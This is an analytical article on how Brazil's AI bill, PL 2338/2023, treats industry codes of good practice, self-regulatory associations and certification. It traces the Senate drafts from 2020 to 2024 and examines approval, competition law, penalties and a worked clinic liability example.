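# Self-regulation, codes of good practice and certification in Brazil's AI bill

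## The bill and how these provisions entered it, 2020 to 2024

Bill 2338 of 2023 (Projeto de Lei 2338/2023, or PL 2338) is Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which was still discussing it in October 2026. Most of the bill sets duties for the companies and public bodies that build or use AI. A smaller part allows them to write codes of good practice, form associations for self-regulation, and have outside bodies certify their systems.

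A company's duties under the bill depend on the risk its system poses. The bill bans systems of "excessive risk", including autonomous weapons and systems that score citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk systems are those used for purposes listed in the bill or in a regulator's rules, such as choosing which students a university admits. They are legal but carry extra duties, chiefly an algorithmic impact assessment, which is an analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights and of the measures against harm. Other systems face lighter rules. Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote the Senate committee's versions of the bill as its rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and recommends which amendments to accept. In *Parecer*, his report of 18 June 2024, Gomes (2024) defended the tiers as asymmetric regulation, in which the burden grows with the risk. The duties fall on "AI agents",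 which in the bill means not software but developers, distributors and deployers (people or organisations that use a system in their own name or for their own benefit).

The bill would join existing regulators in a National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA), coordinated by the data protection regulator, the ANPD, rather than set up a new AI regulator. Federal bodies that already regulate one field, such as the central bank in finance, would keep their power over AI in that field and would not be subordinate to the ANPD. The ANPD would directly regulate activities that have no regulator of their own. A cooperation council, Cria, would write guidelines and give regulators and civil society a permanent forum, and a committee of experts and scientists, Cecia, would provide technical guidance.

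### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the data protection model

Under state regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules. Under strict self-regulation, companies write their own rules and police themselves. Co-regulation lies between the two, with private bodies writing or applying rules within limits that the state sets and supervises. By that definition, most of what the bill labels self-regulation is co-regulation, because regulators approve the codes, and an association's technical criteria must comply with the law and the SIA's binding rules. Brazilian usage is looser. Data Privacy Brasil's legal opinion on the SIA, *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), refers to co-regulation arrangements that may themselves involve self-regulation.

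The bill's codes of good practice follow the model of Article 50 of Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the LGPD. That article allows controllers (who decide how to use personal data) and processors (who handle data on a controller's behalf) to write rules of good practice and governance, alone or through associations. The rules can cover complaints, security, technical standards, training and internal supervision. Whoever writes the rules must publish them and keep them up to date, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, may recognise and publicise them. Article 51 adds only that the ANPD must encourage technical standards that help people control their own data.

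Recognition under the LGPD has limited legal effect. A company can write rules without it, and recognition does not make those rules binding law or release anyone from a duty. Article 52 offers a more tangible benefit, since a policy of good practice and governance is one of the factors the ANPD weighs when it sets a penalty.

The AI bill copies the opening of article 50 of the LGPD almost word for word, replacing controllers and processors with AI agents. It also adopts the LGPD's incentive for following a code. In the June 2024 draft, regulators had to consider voluntary adherence when deciding on penalties, and could treat it as a sign of good faith. The bill goes further than the LGPD by having regulators approve codes, whereas the ANPD has only the option of recognising them, and by describing a self-regulatory association as a legal entity with its own functions, which the LGPD does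 not do.

### From principles to codes, 2020 to 2023

Self-regulation entered the debate before codes of good practice did. The Senate took up PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, after the Chamber had passed it. The bill had ten articles, most of them principles and guidelines. Article 8 left regulation to sectoral bodies with technical competence and instructed them to recognise self-regulation institutions, but it did not define these institutions or give recognition any effect. It was mainly the bill's decentralised approach that survived. Gomes wrote in 2024 that his own text had adopted the bill's reasoning on that point.

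In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists to draft a fuller bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Between March and December it heard 54 speakers at public hearings, received 103 written submissions and held an international seminar. The commission produced a report of more than 900 pages and a draft bill, which Pacheco introduced as PL 2338.

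The bill as introduced had 45 articles in nine chapters, and chapter VI dealt with codes of good practice and governance. AI agents could write these codes individually or through associations, which had no other role. A single "competent authority", which the federal executive would choose later, could set up a procedure for checking whether a code complied with the law, so that it could be approved and published. The 2023 text stayed close to the LGPD, with one central regulator and an optional procedure.

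### The Senate committee's drafts, April to December 2024

The Senate created a temporary committee on AI in August 2023 to examine PL 2338 together with the competing bills. Gomes later said his version had added self-regulation, seals and certifying entities to the chapter on codes, and he called these stronger instruments of regulatory collaboration. His reason was that self-regulation would encourage better governance throughout a system's life cycle. He stated this purpose more than he argued for it, and the successive drafts show more clearly how much authority he was prepared to give private bodies.

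The first committee draft, of 24 April 2024, included self-regulatory bodies as members of the SIA, and some press accounts have described them that way. CADE (2024), Brazil's competition authority, reproduced the relevant article in its comments on the draft, and the article listed both self-regulatory entities and accredited certification entities as members. Within about six weeks, they were no longer members.

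| Committee draft | Members of the SIA |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | A coordinator of the executive's choosing; sectoral regulators; public bodies regulating AI; CADE; self-regulatory entities; accredited certification entities |
| 7 June 2024 | A coordinator of the executive's choosing; sectoral authorities; Cria |
| 18 June 2024 | The ANPD as coordinator; sectoral authorities; Cria; Cecia |

Another article in the April draft went further than the membership provision. It gave the coordinator full power to make rules and impose penalties in activities that had neither a sectoral regulator nor an accredited self-regulation entity. The wording was clumsy, but read literally it meant that an industry without a public regulator could avoid that full power by setting up an accredited body of its own.

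In May 2024, the ANPD asked the Senate to delete the reference to accredited self-regulation entities, arguing that self-regulation should complement state regulation and must not stand in its way (ANPD, 2024). It proposed no change to the chapter on codes or to the membership list. CADE's suggested wording for the list also kept both categories of private members and corrected only CADE's own name.

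The ANPD had an interest in the outcome. In the same document, it presented itself as the most suitable body to lead the system, asked for the exclusive right to impose the law's penalties, and wanted its powers over AI to prevail over those of other public bodies. Its objection is still sound, because under a subordinate clause in the April draft, private accreditation could have left a whole line of business without a public authority holding full powers over it.

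An earlier report also titled *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), which, judging by its contents, is the 7 June report, dropped both the clause and the private members. The timing fits the ANPD's request but does not by itself prove that the request caused the change. The ANPD did not get everything it wanted, because the coordinator kept full powers only where no sectoral regulator existed. The ANPD had called this division between "full" and partial competence hard to operate in practice.

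Under the June text, sectoral authorities would approve codes within their own fields, inform the coordinator, and follow its general rules on how to examine, publish and update them. The coordinator would approve codes and self-regulation for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks and so belong to no single sector. A separate section allowed AI agents to form non-profit associations for self-regulation, though these no longer took the place of a regulator. The section did not require official recognition or accreditation, which both PL 21/2020 and the April draft had provided for in some form, so an association could exist without a regulator's permission.

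Eleven days later, the second June report named the ANPD as coordinator and added an expert committee, Cecia, partly in response to Senator Marcos Pontes, who had proposed a national AI council and an interdisciplinary advisory body. Gomes also accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira that required Cria to keep in contact with civil society as well as public bodies.

Under the same report, the ANPD would issue general guidance on certificates and on accreditation, the official confirmation that a certifying body is competent. Sectoral authorities would accredit the certifying bodies and could also certify AI systems directly. Certifiers, which had been members of the regulatory system in April, would instead be supervised by it.

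By early July senators had filed well over a hundred amendments to PL 2338. Several, from Izalci Lucas and Vanderlan Cardoso, concerned standards and certification. Gomes, in *Complementação de voto*, his supplement of 4 July 2024, dealt with them as follows:

- He accepted amendments 108 and 125, which added the adoption of internationally recognised standards, best practices, models and certifications to the functions of self-regulation.
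- He accepted in part amendments 106 and 127, so that the coordinator would encourage the use of such standards and certifications.
- He accepted in part amendments 107 and 127, so that sectoral authorities would certify systems and accredit certifiers only within the powers that the law already gives them.

He justified the first of these changes only by saying that it followed logically and protected the public interest. The change matters more than this suggests, because an association may now adopt a standard written abroad instead of drafting its own. He rejected amendments that would have altered the coordinator's powers and the penalties because, in his view, the text already balanced the ANPD against the sectoral authorities. He also rejected a group of amendments on governance, explaining that singling out any one economic sector would break the logic of a general law that leaves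 such rules to sectoral authorities. Most codes go to those authorities for approval for the same reason.

The committee held another hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, on 4 September 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 22ª Reunião*, 2024). In a second supplement late in the year, also titled *Complementação de voto*, Gomes used the word "co-regulation" to justify two changes. First, he removed the definition of a compliance officer, which the June text had described as a person or committee appointed by the AI agent to deal with affected people and regulators and to oversee the ethical use of its systems. He did this to avoid making companies' internal structures rigid and to preserve their discretion "in the logic of co-regulation". Second, he allowed certifying bodies to help classify and manage risk.

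The two are quite different, although they share a name. When certifiers help to classify risk, private bodies do regulatory work inside a public framework, which is co-regulation in the ordinary sense. Dropping the officer just leaves a decision to the company. Gomes placed both in a wider shift towards regulation after the fact. He contrasted this shift with a European approach that he described as precautionary and that critics had called disproportionate and static.

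The preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that classifies a system by risk, changed in the same round. Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting it, and Gomes refused because of its importance for classifying systems. He then accepted part of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli and turned the assessment from a legal obligation into a good practice. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the assessment is that important for deciding which systems are high-risk, making it voluntary makes classification depend more on the regulators' lists and on whatever the companies' codes require.

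## Codes and self-regulatory associations in the Senate text

Article 40 of the Senate text covers codes of good practice, and article 41 covers self-regulatory associations. According to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), 31 floor amendments to the committee's version failed, and the full Senate adjusted the wording of only one article, on the public database of high-risk systems. The Senate attached a revised text on 19 December 2024 and sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

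### What a code may contain

Any AI agent (a developer, distributor or deployer) may write a code, alone or through an association. The bill's definitions of these roles cover public bodies as well as companies, so a public hospital that uses AI could write one. A consumer group could write one only if it built, distributed or used AI itself.

In the final text, which the law firm Campos Thomaz hosts in English translation, a code sets out how its signatories organise and run their AI work. It can cover largely the same subjects as the data protection law, including complaints and internal supervision, as well as obligations specific to one sector. These subjects appear to be optional, and nothing in article 40 makes a code invalid for leaving some out. Drafters must consider a system's purpose, the likelihood and gravity of its risks and benefits, and its possible effects on vulnerable groups,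 along the lines of an algorithmic impact assessment.

Developers and deployers may also set up their own governance programmes. The clause omits distributors without explanation. A programme would have to commit the organisation to internal processes for avoiding harm and keeping its methods proportionate to legitimate purposes. It would have to suit the scale of the operations and their potential for harm, and build trust with affected people through transparency and participation. It would also have to be part of the organisation's general governance, be subject to internal and external supervision, and include plans for reversing harmful results. The organisation would have to update it constantly, based on monitoring and periodic assessments. Finally, it would need internal procedures for integrity, auditing and whistleblowing, and for putting codes of ethics into effect.

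A programme needs no approval, because the approval clause mentions only codes. The article also does not specify who the external supervisors should be, so the company could apparently choose and pay an auditor to fill that role.

### How approval works

Suppose a group of banks writes a code for AI systems that decide on loans. Under article 40, § 4, which keeps the June draft's procedure, the central bank would examine the code according to the ANPD's general rules, approve it and inform the ANPD. The central bank could act only within its existing legal powers, so it could not approve a clause on using the same software in hospitals.

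The ANPD's influence on such a code is procedural. It has a right to be told of the approval, but article 40 does not specify when and gives it no veto, and the central bank is not subordinate to it. On this reading, a regulator could follow the procedure and still approve a code that the ANPD thought weak.

| What the code covers | Who would approve it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a field with a federal regulator | That regulator, which informs the ANPD | Stated in art. 40, § 4 |
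| General-purpose AI | The ANPD | Stated in art. 33, sole paragraph |
| AI in a field without a federal regulator | Probably the ANPD | Inferred from arts. 47 and 49 |
| AI in several regulated fields | Probably each regulator, for its own field | Inferred from art. 40, § 4 |

No article specifies who approves codes in a field without a regulator, but there is a strong, though not conclusive, case that the ANPD can. Article 47 makes it the "residual regulator" in those fields, with full powers to make rules, supervise and punish, and article 49 instructs it to promote codes and self-regulation. Approving codes fits within those powers. However, article 40 gives the task of approval to sectoral authorities, and article 33 expressly gives it to the ANPD for general-purpose AI, so a lawyer could argue that the Senate would also have expressly given the ANPD this task in unregulated fields if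 it had wanted to. On that reading, companies in those fields could write codes that nobody had the power to approve, which is hard to reconcile with the ANPD's instruction to promote them.

Senators Marcos Rogério, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus all proposed deleting article 47. Portinho and Mecias de Jesus objected that the draft granted the same full powers twice, in articles 46 and 47, and concentrated too much authority in the ANPD. Gomes answered that the provision filled a gap and created no overlap. The final text grants the powers once, in article 47. Data Privacy Brasil later examined whether Brazilian law has a concept of a residual regulator, and how that role might conflict with the ANPD's task of setting guidelines for sectoral authorities. Its opinion covers only state regulation, so any conclusion about the approval of codes in unregulated fields is an inference.

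The bill lets the ANPD sign agreements with other SIA members on how to coordinate their powers. For a code that covers several regulated fields, such an agreement could name a lead regulator.

The arrangement also depends on the federal executive. Gomes's draft of 3 December established the SIA, but the final text only authorises the executive to establish it, and a further executive act would list the member bodies. Until then, companies could not be sure which regulators would handle codes, or whether the ANPD would issue its rules on procedure before the first applications.

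### General-purpose AI and what a code is worth

Article 30 deals separately with developers of general-purpose and generative AI systems that carry systemic risk, which the bill defines as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. Before commercial release, these developers must describe the model, document its tests and remaining risks, use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data. They must also design for energy efficiency and write clear technical documentation. Under § 2, they may write or join codes of good practice "to demonstrate compliance" with these obligations.

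For other AI agents, Article 40, § 3 keeps only the June draft's weaker incentive, under which regulators may count joining a code as a sign of good faith when deciding on penalties. A bank that follows an approved code on lending can therefore ask for a lighter penalty after a regulator finds a breach, whereas the developer of a large language model can offer its code as evidence that there was no breach.

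It is uncertain how much that evidence would count, because Article 30 creates no presumption of compliance and does not oblige the ANPD to accept a code as sufficient. Following a code would also prove little about some of the duties, such as publishing a summary of training data, which a developer either has or has not done. A code could still specify how detailed the summary should be. Codes would be more useful for open-ended duties, such as testing for "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

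The scope of such a code shrank late in the process. Article 31 of Gomes's 3 December draft required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information before release. The minutes of the committee's meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record that he removed the article two days later, citing freedom of expression. The duties left in article 30 are largely about documentation, so a code that follows them can also be largely about documentation.

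The ANPD approves the codes for general-purpose AI under article 33. In Gomes's Portuguese draft, these are "códigos de conduta e de autorregulação", which most naturally means codes of conduct and of self-regulation. The English translation loses the second "de" and can be read to mean that the ANPD approves self-regulation itself, including the associations that practise it. The Portuguese supports the narrower reading, that the ANPD approves the codes but has no power to license an association.

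Article 33 also mentions only general-purpose systems, although article 30 covers generative ones as well. The mismatch probably comes from an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira that added generative AI to article 30 without changing the approval clause to match. A tool that only clones voices is generative but hardly general-purpose, so its developer could not tell from the text whether to submit a code to the ANPD or to a sectoral authority.

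A more basic problem with approval, under both routes, is that neither article 30, § 2 nor article 40, § 3 requires the code to be approved. Read literally, these provisions would let a company claim good faith for joining a code that no regulator had examined. Regulators would presumably give an approved code more weight, and the ANPD's rules could say so, but the bill attaches no legal effect to approval. For an ordinary company, the text gives a firmer place to a voluntary preliminary assessment of its own system than to a code that a regulator has checked. Under article 12, an AI agent may use the result of that assessment to demonstrate compliance with the bill's requirements on security, transparency and ethics.

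Codes could still gain influence indirectly. Many of the bill's duties depend on the "state of the art", which it defines partly by reference to consolidated good practices. Article 16 also requires regulators to consider how good practices develop when they reclassify high-risk systems. If most of an industry adopted a code, its contents could become the standard for what the law reasonably requires, even of companies that never joined. That effect could matter more than any discount on a fine, but it is an inference from the definitions, and the bill does not expressly give codes this role.

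### Associations and competition law

An association under article 41 is a voluntary, non-profit body under private law, and its self-regulation may include six functions:

1. setting technical criteria for AI systems, including standardisation, prudential criteria and concerted action by members;
2. sharing experience of using AI, without exchanging competitively sensitive information;
3. defining, for a particular context, the governance structures that the bill provides for;
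4. setting criteria for asking the ANPD or other SIA authorities to take precautionary measures;
5. running a channel through which members or anyone else can report risks;
6. adopting internationally recognised standards, best practices and certification models.

Gomes's draft of 3 December gave self-regulatory associations five functions, with the reporting channel and the criteria for precautionary measures in a single item. The Senate text lists the channel as a separate function, open to non-members. Under the fourth function, an association can decide when to call in a regulator, but only the state can order a measure.

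Under the first function, the technical criteria must comply with the law and the SIA's binding rules, and they must not impede technological development. The term "binding rules" matches article 46, which lets the ANPD, together with the other SIA members, issue binding general rules on what to publish about the use of AI systems, how to prepare impact assessments, and how to report serious incidents. A broader reading would also include the rules that sectoral authorities make for their own fields. This reading makes more sense, since an association could hardly exempt banks from the central bank's rules.

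The condition that an association not "impede" technological development is odder, because it limits how strict an industry may be with itself. An association that told its members to stop using an unsafe technique could be accused of holding technology back, and the bill does not define "impede".

Writing codes is not among the six functions, but an association may do it under article 40, with a regulator's approval. If it issues the same content as technical criteria under article 41, no clause requires approval, at least outside general-purpose AI. The criteria must still be lawful, but no authority has to check them beforehand. An association could therefore avoid scrutiny by calling its rules technical criteria, although it would then have a weaker claim to the good-faith benefit, which article 40 attaches to codes and governance measures.

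Article 41 subjects associations to Brazil's competition law, Law 12.529 of 2011, and prohibits any action that may restrict free competition. This is in tension with the permission for "concerted action", since competition authorities routinely scrutinize agreements between competitors. A joint refusal to buy from suppliers that fail a safety test, for example, might both protect the public and shut out a rival. The article neither exempts such cases nor provides a procedure for clearing them in advance with CADE, the competition authority. A cautious association would probably limit itself to setting standards and sharing experience, and avoid anything to do with prices.

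In its comments of May 2024, CADE saw particular danger in pricing, warning that algorithms can help competitors coordinate without an explicit agreement and can make the conduct harder to detect. It proposed that SIA bodies should pass on any relevant information they found while inspecting companies, and that CADE itself should be able to order access to the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The final text contains both provisions. Associations have no such reporting duty, since they are not SIA bodies, and it is doubtful whether a regulator's reading of a code to approve it counts as an inspection.

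CADE also warned that costly state regulation can entrench established companies, because smaller ones struggle to pay for compliance. The danger is at least as great when the largest developers write the technical criteria, and article 41 has no rule on who may join an association or how members vote.

### What the two articles leave out

Neither article sets a deadline for deciding on a code. A sectoral authority could take two years, and the bill does not specify whether silence counts as approval or refusal. The ANPD could set a time limit in its general rules, but it has no deadline for issuing them. The final text also lacks a test for approval, leaving the regulator to work out what to check, whereas the 2023 bill described a check that the code complied with the law.

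Affected people have no seat in an association and no guaranteed say before a regulator approves a code. They appear in the text as possible complainants, as users of the reporting channel and as people whose interests those writing a code must consider. Elsewhere, the Senate text requires regulators to allow participation before they add new uses to the high-risk list, and requires the ANPD to hold a public consultation on its rules for sanctions. The Senate could have required a consultation on codes too. The text does even less to protect associations' independence, with no rules on conflicts of interest, funding or outside board members. Non-profit status does not guarantee independence, because a non-profit body can still depend entirely on the companies whose conduct it is supposed to improve.

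The bill sets no separate penalty for breaking a code. Its sanctions apply to violations of the law, so a company that broke a promise that went beyond its legal duties would risk, at most, its claim to good faith. An association could expel such a member under its own statutes, but the six functions listed in the bill do not include monitoring or disciplining members, and without these self-regulation is only advice. The list is probably not exhaustive, since the Portuguese verb means "may comprise", and an association could take on those tasks by agreement with its members.

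Article 40 also has no procedure for withdrawing approval from a code that has failed or that its signatories ignore. It provides only for periodic updates. Certifying bodies, by comparison, would face continuous monitoring and accreditation that expires.

Associations have no official recognition and no place in the SIA. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), a news report from the day of the vote, still listed self-regulation entities among the system's members, months after they had been removed from the draft. Gomes also rejected an amendment by Senator Laércio Oliveira that would have given three seats to business confederations. According to Senado Federal, he told the committee on 5 December that the SIA existed to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors.

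## Certification and the duties that stay mandatory

Certifying bodies would also be outside the SIA, but regulators would have more control over them than over the associations. Under article 34, in the translation that Campos Thomaz hosts, the ANPD and the sectoral authorities may accredit Brazilian or international conformity assessment bodies, which check whether a company has the governance measures and internal processes that regulators require.

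### From accreditation to certificate

For an organisation that wanted to assess hospitals' use of AI, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The ANPD sets general criteria for accreditation. It sets the specific criteria together with the sectoral authorities, in line with international technical standards.
2. The ANPD or the health regulator accredits the organisation for a limited period. The SIA fixes the length of that period and the conditions for renewal.
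3. The ANPD enters the organisation in a public register, which shows the scope of each accreditation.
4. The organisation assesses hospitals, in more or less depth according to the complexity and potential risk of their systems. Later regulation would define these levels.
5. Regulators monitor the organisation continuously and reassess its competence from time to time.

The ANPD and the sectoral authorities may jointly sign mutual recognition agreements with international accreditation organisations to make assessments from other countries easier to recognise. Recognition would not be automatic, so a developer with a European assessment could not assume that it counted in Brazil.

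The assessment covers less than the word "certification" suggests. An assessor could confirm that a hospital documents its tests and records how much staff supervise the software, without checking whether the software reads scans correctly. One paragraph of article 34, however, refers to the conformity of "the use of AI systems", which might let regulators require tests of the system itself, though the text doesn't settle this.

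Article 34 does not mention certificates, although the heading above it does. Article 46 leaves them to the ANPD's general guidelines, which would have to settle basic matters such as how long a certificate lasts and what happens to it when the system changes or the certifier loses its accreditation. The June 2024 draft let sectoral authorities certify systems, but the final list of their powers only lets them encourage certification. Unaccredited consultancies could apparently keep selling their own seals, and a buyer would have to check the register to tell these from certificates issued by accredited certifiers.

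Article 16 allows regulators to accredit bodies for an earlier task, helping companies identify and classify the risks of their systems. Gomes defended this, among other changes, as co-regulation. A company would choose its own adviser, presumably pay for the work, and usually prefer a low classification, so the adviser would have an incentive to understate the risks. The bill does not stop one body from classifying a system and later assessing the company that uses it. As a check, the ANPD may reclassify a system in collaboration with the sectoral authorities, after hearing the company. It may also order an algorithmic impact assessment.

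### No compulsory certificate and no presumption

Under Brazil's bill, certification would be optional, even for high-risk systems, and an external body would carry it out. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before high-risk systems go on sale or into use. Providers generally carry out this assessment internally unless the system is part of a product that other EU legislation already covers, according to *Certification and Conformity Assessment*, a guide on the Portuguese government's digital portal.

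A Brazilian sectoral authority might still try to make certification compulsory in its own field. Article 48 lets it issue specific rules on high-risk activities, and article 21 keeps high-risk systems subject to their sector's existing legislation. A company could object that article 34 lets regulators accredit assessors but does not require companies to hire them. The Chamber could also change the rule. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would not take place until after that year's elections.

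A certificate would not create a presumption of compliance either. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. *Guia evaluacion de conformidad*, a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, covers these presumptions and the standards. A Brazilian regulator could accept a certificate as evidence of careful governance and still find a breach. As with codes, the bill gives certificates a less clear role as evidence than it gives a company's own preliminary assessment.

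The timetable in article 80 also limits what certificates could do at the start. Regulators could not accredit certification bodies under article 34 until 730 days after publication, the same day the duties for high-risk systems would take effect, so no company could hold a certificate from a body accredited under that article when its duties began. The rules for general-purpose and generative AI would apply after 180 days, about a year and a half before regulators could accredit anyone. The ANPD could prepare its guidelines in the meantime, because article 46 would apply from publication.

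### The optional preliminary assessment

Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment a good practice rather than a duty, but a regulator may count it in a company's favour when setting a penalty. It may also earn the company priority in a conformity assessment, which presumably means a shorter wait rather than an easier test. A developer or deployer that disputes a high-risk classification may attach its assessment to a reasoned petition to the sectoral authority.

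The assessment is less optional than article 12 suggests. A sectoral authority may request one, and the article does not specify what happens if the company refuses. Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to carry one out. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their assessments with the sectoral authority, and article 23 requires public bodies to publish theirs for high-risk systems. Articles 23 and 25 might apply only where an assessment exists, but they seem to be left over from the drafts in which it was compulsory. A later proposal would make it compulsory again.

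Article 12 also lets sectoral authorities simplify or waive the assessment. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the paragraph that allows this, arguing that a voluntary assessment needs no waiver. His objection was reasonable, at least for ordinary systems, but the Senate kept the paragraph.

### What no code or certificate removes

| Duty or power | What it involves | Articles |
|---|---|---|
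| Prohibited uses | No AI for, among other things, exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that harm them, predicting crime from personality traits, or producing child sexual abuse material; developers must take steps to prevent such uses | 13 |
| Governance of high-risk systems | Documentation, security and reliability tests, measures against discriminatory bias, information that lets people interpret results | 17, 18 |
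| Algorithmic impact assessment | Assessment before release, updates throughout the system's life, publication of the conclusions subject to trade secrets | 25 to 28 |
| Warnings and incident reports | Immediate notice of unexpected, relevant risks; reports of serious incidents | 25, 42 |
| Individual rights | For all systems, information, privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination; for high-risk systems, also explanation, challenge and human review | 5, 6 |
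| Audits | The ANPD may audit high-risk systems or order an audit | 49 |
| Civil liability | Compensation under existing law | 35 to 39 |

Regulators can relax some of these duties. Sectoral authorities may waive or relax governance measures according to an agent's role, and may ease the impact assessment within the ANPD's general rules. They must also set different criteria for small businesses and startups that help develop the national technology industry. In a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial, regulators may suspend rules within their own jurisdiction. An industry cannot relax its duties through its own code, so if a code left out tests for bias, its signatories would still have to take the measures against bias that the law requires.

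Regulators also have some influence over how demanding the duties are. Article 25 gives both the ANPD and the sectoral authorities a say in the criteria for impact assessments and in how often companies update them. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (September 2025) proposed that the sectoral authorities no longer make rules on the assessment procedure. If both they and the ANPD made those rules, a company might face a different procedure in each sector.

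Under article 42, a company need not report a serious incident until the sectoral authority has set a deadline and criteria for judging severity, so a slow regulator could leave the reporting duty without effect for years. The duty in article 25 to warn the authority immediately about an unexpected risk would partly fill this gap, because it does not depend on those rules.

The bill itself also limits the rights of affected people. Under article 8, for example, a high-risk system can operate without human supervision if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company adopts effective alternatives. A code may set up a complaints procedure, but a person can still take the matter to the competent administrative body or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

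The Senate retreated from the original bill's rules on compensation. According to Campos Thomaz's *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligencia artificial no Brasil* (2023), the original 2023 bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault, and presumed fault for other systems. The Senate text refers consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. A court must consider the system's autonomy, its degree of risk and the nature of the parties when choosing the liability regime.

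The change probably matters less to consumers, because the consumer code already makes suppliers liable for defective products and services without proof of fault, with exceptions such as individual professionals. It matters more to someone like a job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects, who is not the employer's customer and may have to prove fault. Article 37 helps such people to some extent by requiring a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

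### How regulators would set a penalty

Article 50 provides for a warning, a fine, publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, suspension of the system, and a ban on processing certain databases. Public bodies can face all of these penalties except the fine.

The article lists twelve factors for choosing and scaling a sanction. Voluntary governance can be relevant to three of them: the offender's good faith, its "repeated and demonstrated" use of internal mechanisms that reduce risk, and its adoption of a good practices and governance policy. The internal mechanisms include impact analysis and the effective implementation of a code of ethics, so a code that nobody follows should do little to reduce the sanction. The gravity of the offence, the degree of damage, repeat offences and any advantage gained can all count against the offender.

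The text sets no percentage for any factor and no fixed discount for following a code or holding a certificate. It also leaves open whether one code could count three times, as good faith, as an internal mechanism and as a governance policy. The ANPD would have to answer such questions in a published method for calculating sanctions, after a public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis.

Even with good conduct, an offender would receive at least a fine for a prohibited use, and a company would also face partial or total suspension of its activities. The prohibitions would apply 180 days after publication, but article 50, which contains the sanctions, would apply only after 730 days. For about eighteen months, the bill's own sanctions would therefore not be available.

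The fine has two ceilings, and the English translation does not make clear how they combine. BMA, a Brazilian law firm, gave the 2023 bill's formula in Portuguese as a fine "limitada, no total, a R$50 milhões por infração" (limited, in total, to R$50 million per violation), "sendo" (being), for a private company, up to 2% of revenue. This most naturally means that the percentage applies within the total limit, so the lower figure is the ceiling. A rejected amendment by de Jesus also called the limit a "limite total", and the final text keeps the same structure and refers to the "total limit" again for preventive fines.

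| Group's annual revenue in Brazil, excluding taxes | 2% of revenue | Fixed limit | Highest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R$400 million | R$8 million | R$50 million | R$8 million |
| R$4 billion | R$80 million | R$50 million | R$50 million |

Once revenue passes R$2.5 billion, the fixed R$50 million limit caps the fine, so the maximum falls as a share of revenue, to 1.25% for the larger group in the table. For an individual developer, the only limit is R$50 million, although the regulator must consider the offender's economic condition.

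### An example: software that misses tumours

Suppose a private chain of clinics uses AI software to look for tumours in lung scans. The software is high-risk because its errors could seriously harm patients. The chain follows a code that the health regulator has approved, and an accredited body has certified its governance. After the clinics install new scanners, the software starts missing tumours, and several patients receive treatment months too late.

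Even if the certificate was accurate when the chain received it, the chain must immediately tell the health regulator and the software's developer about the unexpected risk, and notify patients where necessary. If the regulator has set the deadline and criteria, the chain must also file a serious incident report. It must update its impact assessment if the new scanners significantly changed the system, and it probably must do so anyway because of what the failure revealed. Patients can ask for an explanation of the software's result and for a human to review it.

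The health regulator can order the chain to limit the damage, and the ANPD can audit the system. The ANPD may also take preventive measures before a final decision if it has good reason to fear irreparable harm. The English version calls one of these measures a "punitive fine", but the Portuguese term in de Jesus's amendment is "multa cominatória", a fine meant to pressure a company into obeying an order.

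The chain can receive an ordinary fine only if it broke the law, and harm alone is not a violation. If it tested the software properly with the new scanners and met its other duties, there may be nothing to punish. If it skipped those tests, even though its own code required them, the regulator could find that it breached the duty to document tests of reliability and security.

The chain would point to its code and certificate as signs of good faith and sound governance. The regulator could reply that the chain caused grave harm by not following that code. The chain would risk a fine of up to R$8 million for that violation if its group revenue were R$400 million, and up to R$50 million if it were R$4 billion. The ceiling applies to each violation, so a failure to warn the regulator could bring a separate fine.

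Sanctions under consumer or data protection law could apply in addition to the bill's own. Senator Esperidião Amin objected that the bill allowed several penalties for the same conduct, but he withdrew his amendment. De Jesus's amendment would have barred a further administrative sanction if another for the same act had already become final. In the final text, an earlier sanction is only a factor for the regulator to weigh.

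None of these ceilings limits compensation. Article 50 preserves the duty to repair the damage in full, whatever the administrative penalty, so the patients could together recover more than R$8 million even if the regulator imposed no fine. They would probably sue under the consumer code, which would not require them to prove that the chain was careless. The chain could still dispute whether the service was defective or whether the delay caused the harm, but the judge might require it to prove its side. Its certificate would be a weak defence against the patients' claim, but could help more in a dispute with the developer over who should bear the cost, if the outcome depended on which of them had taken reasonable care.

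## Industry, civil society and the Chamber of Deputies, 2024 to 2026

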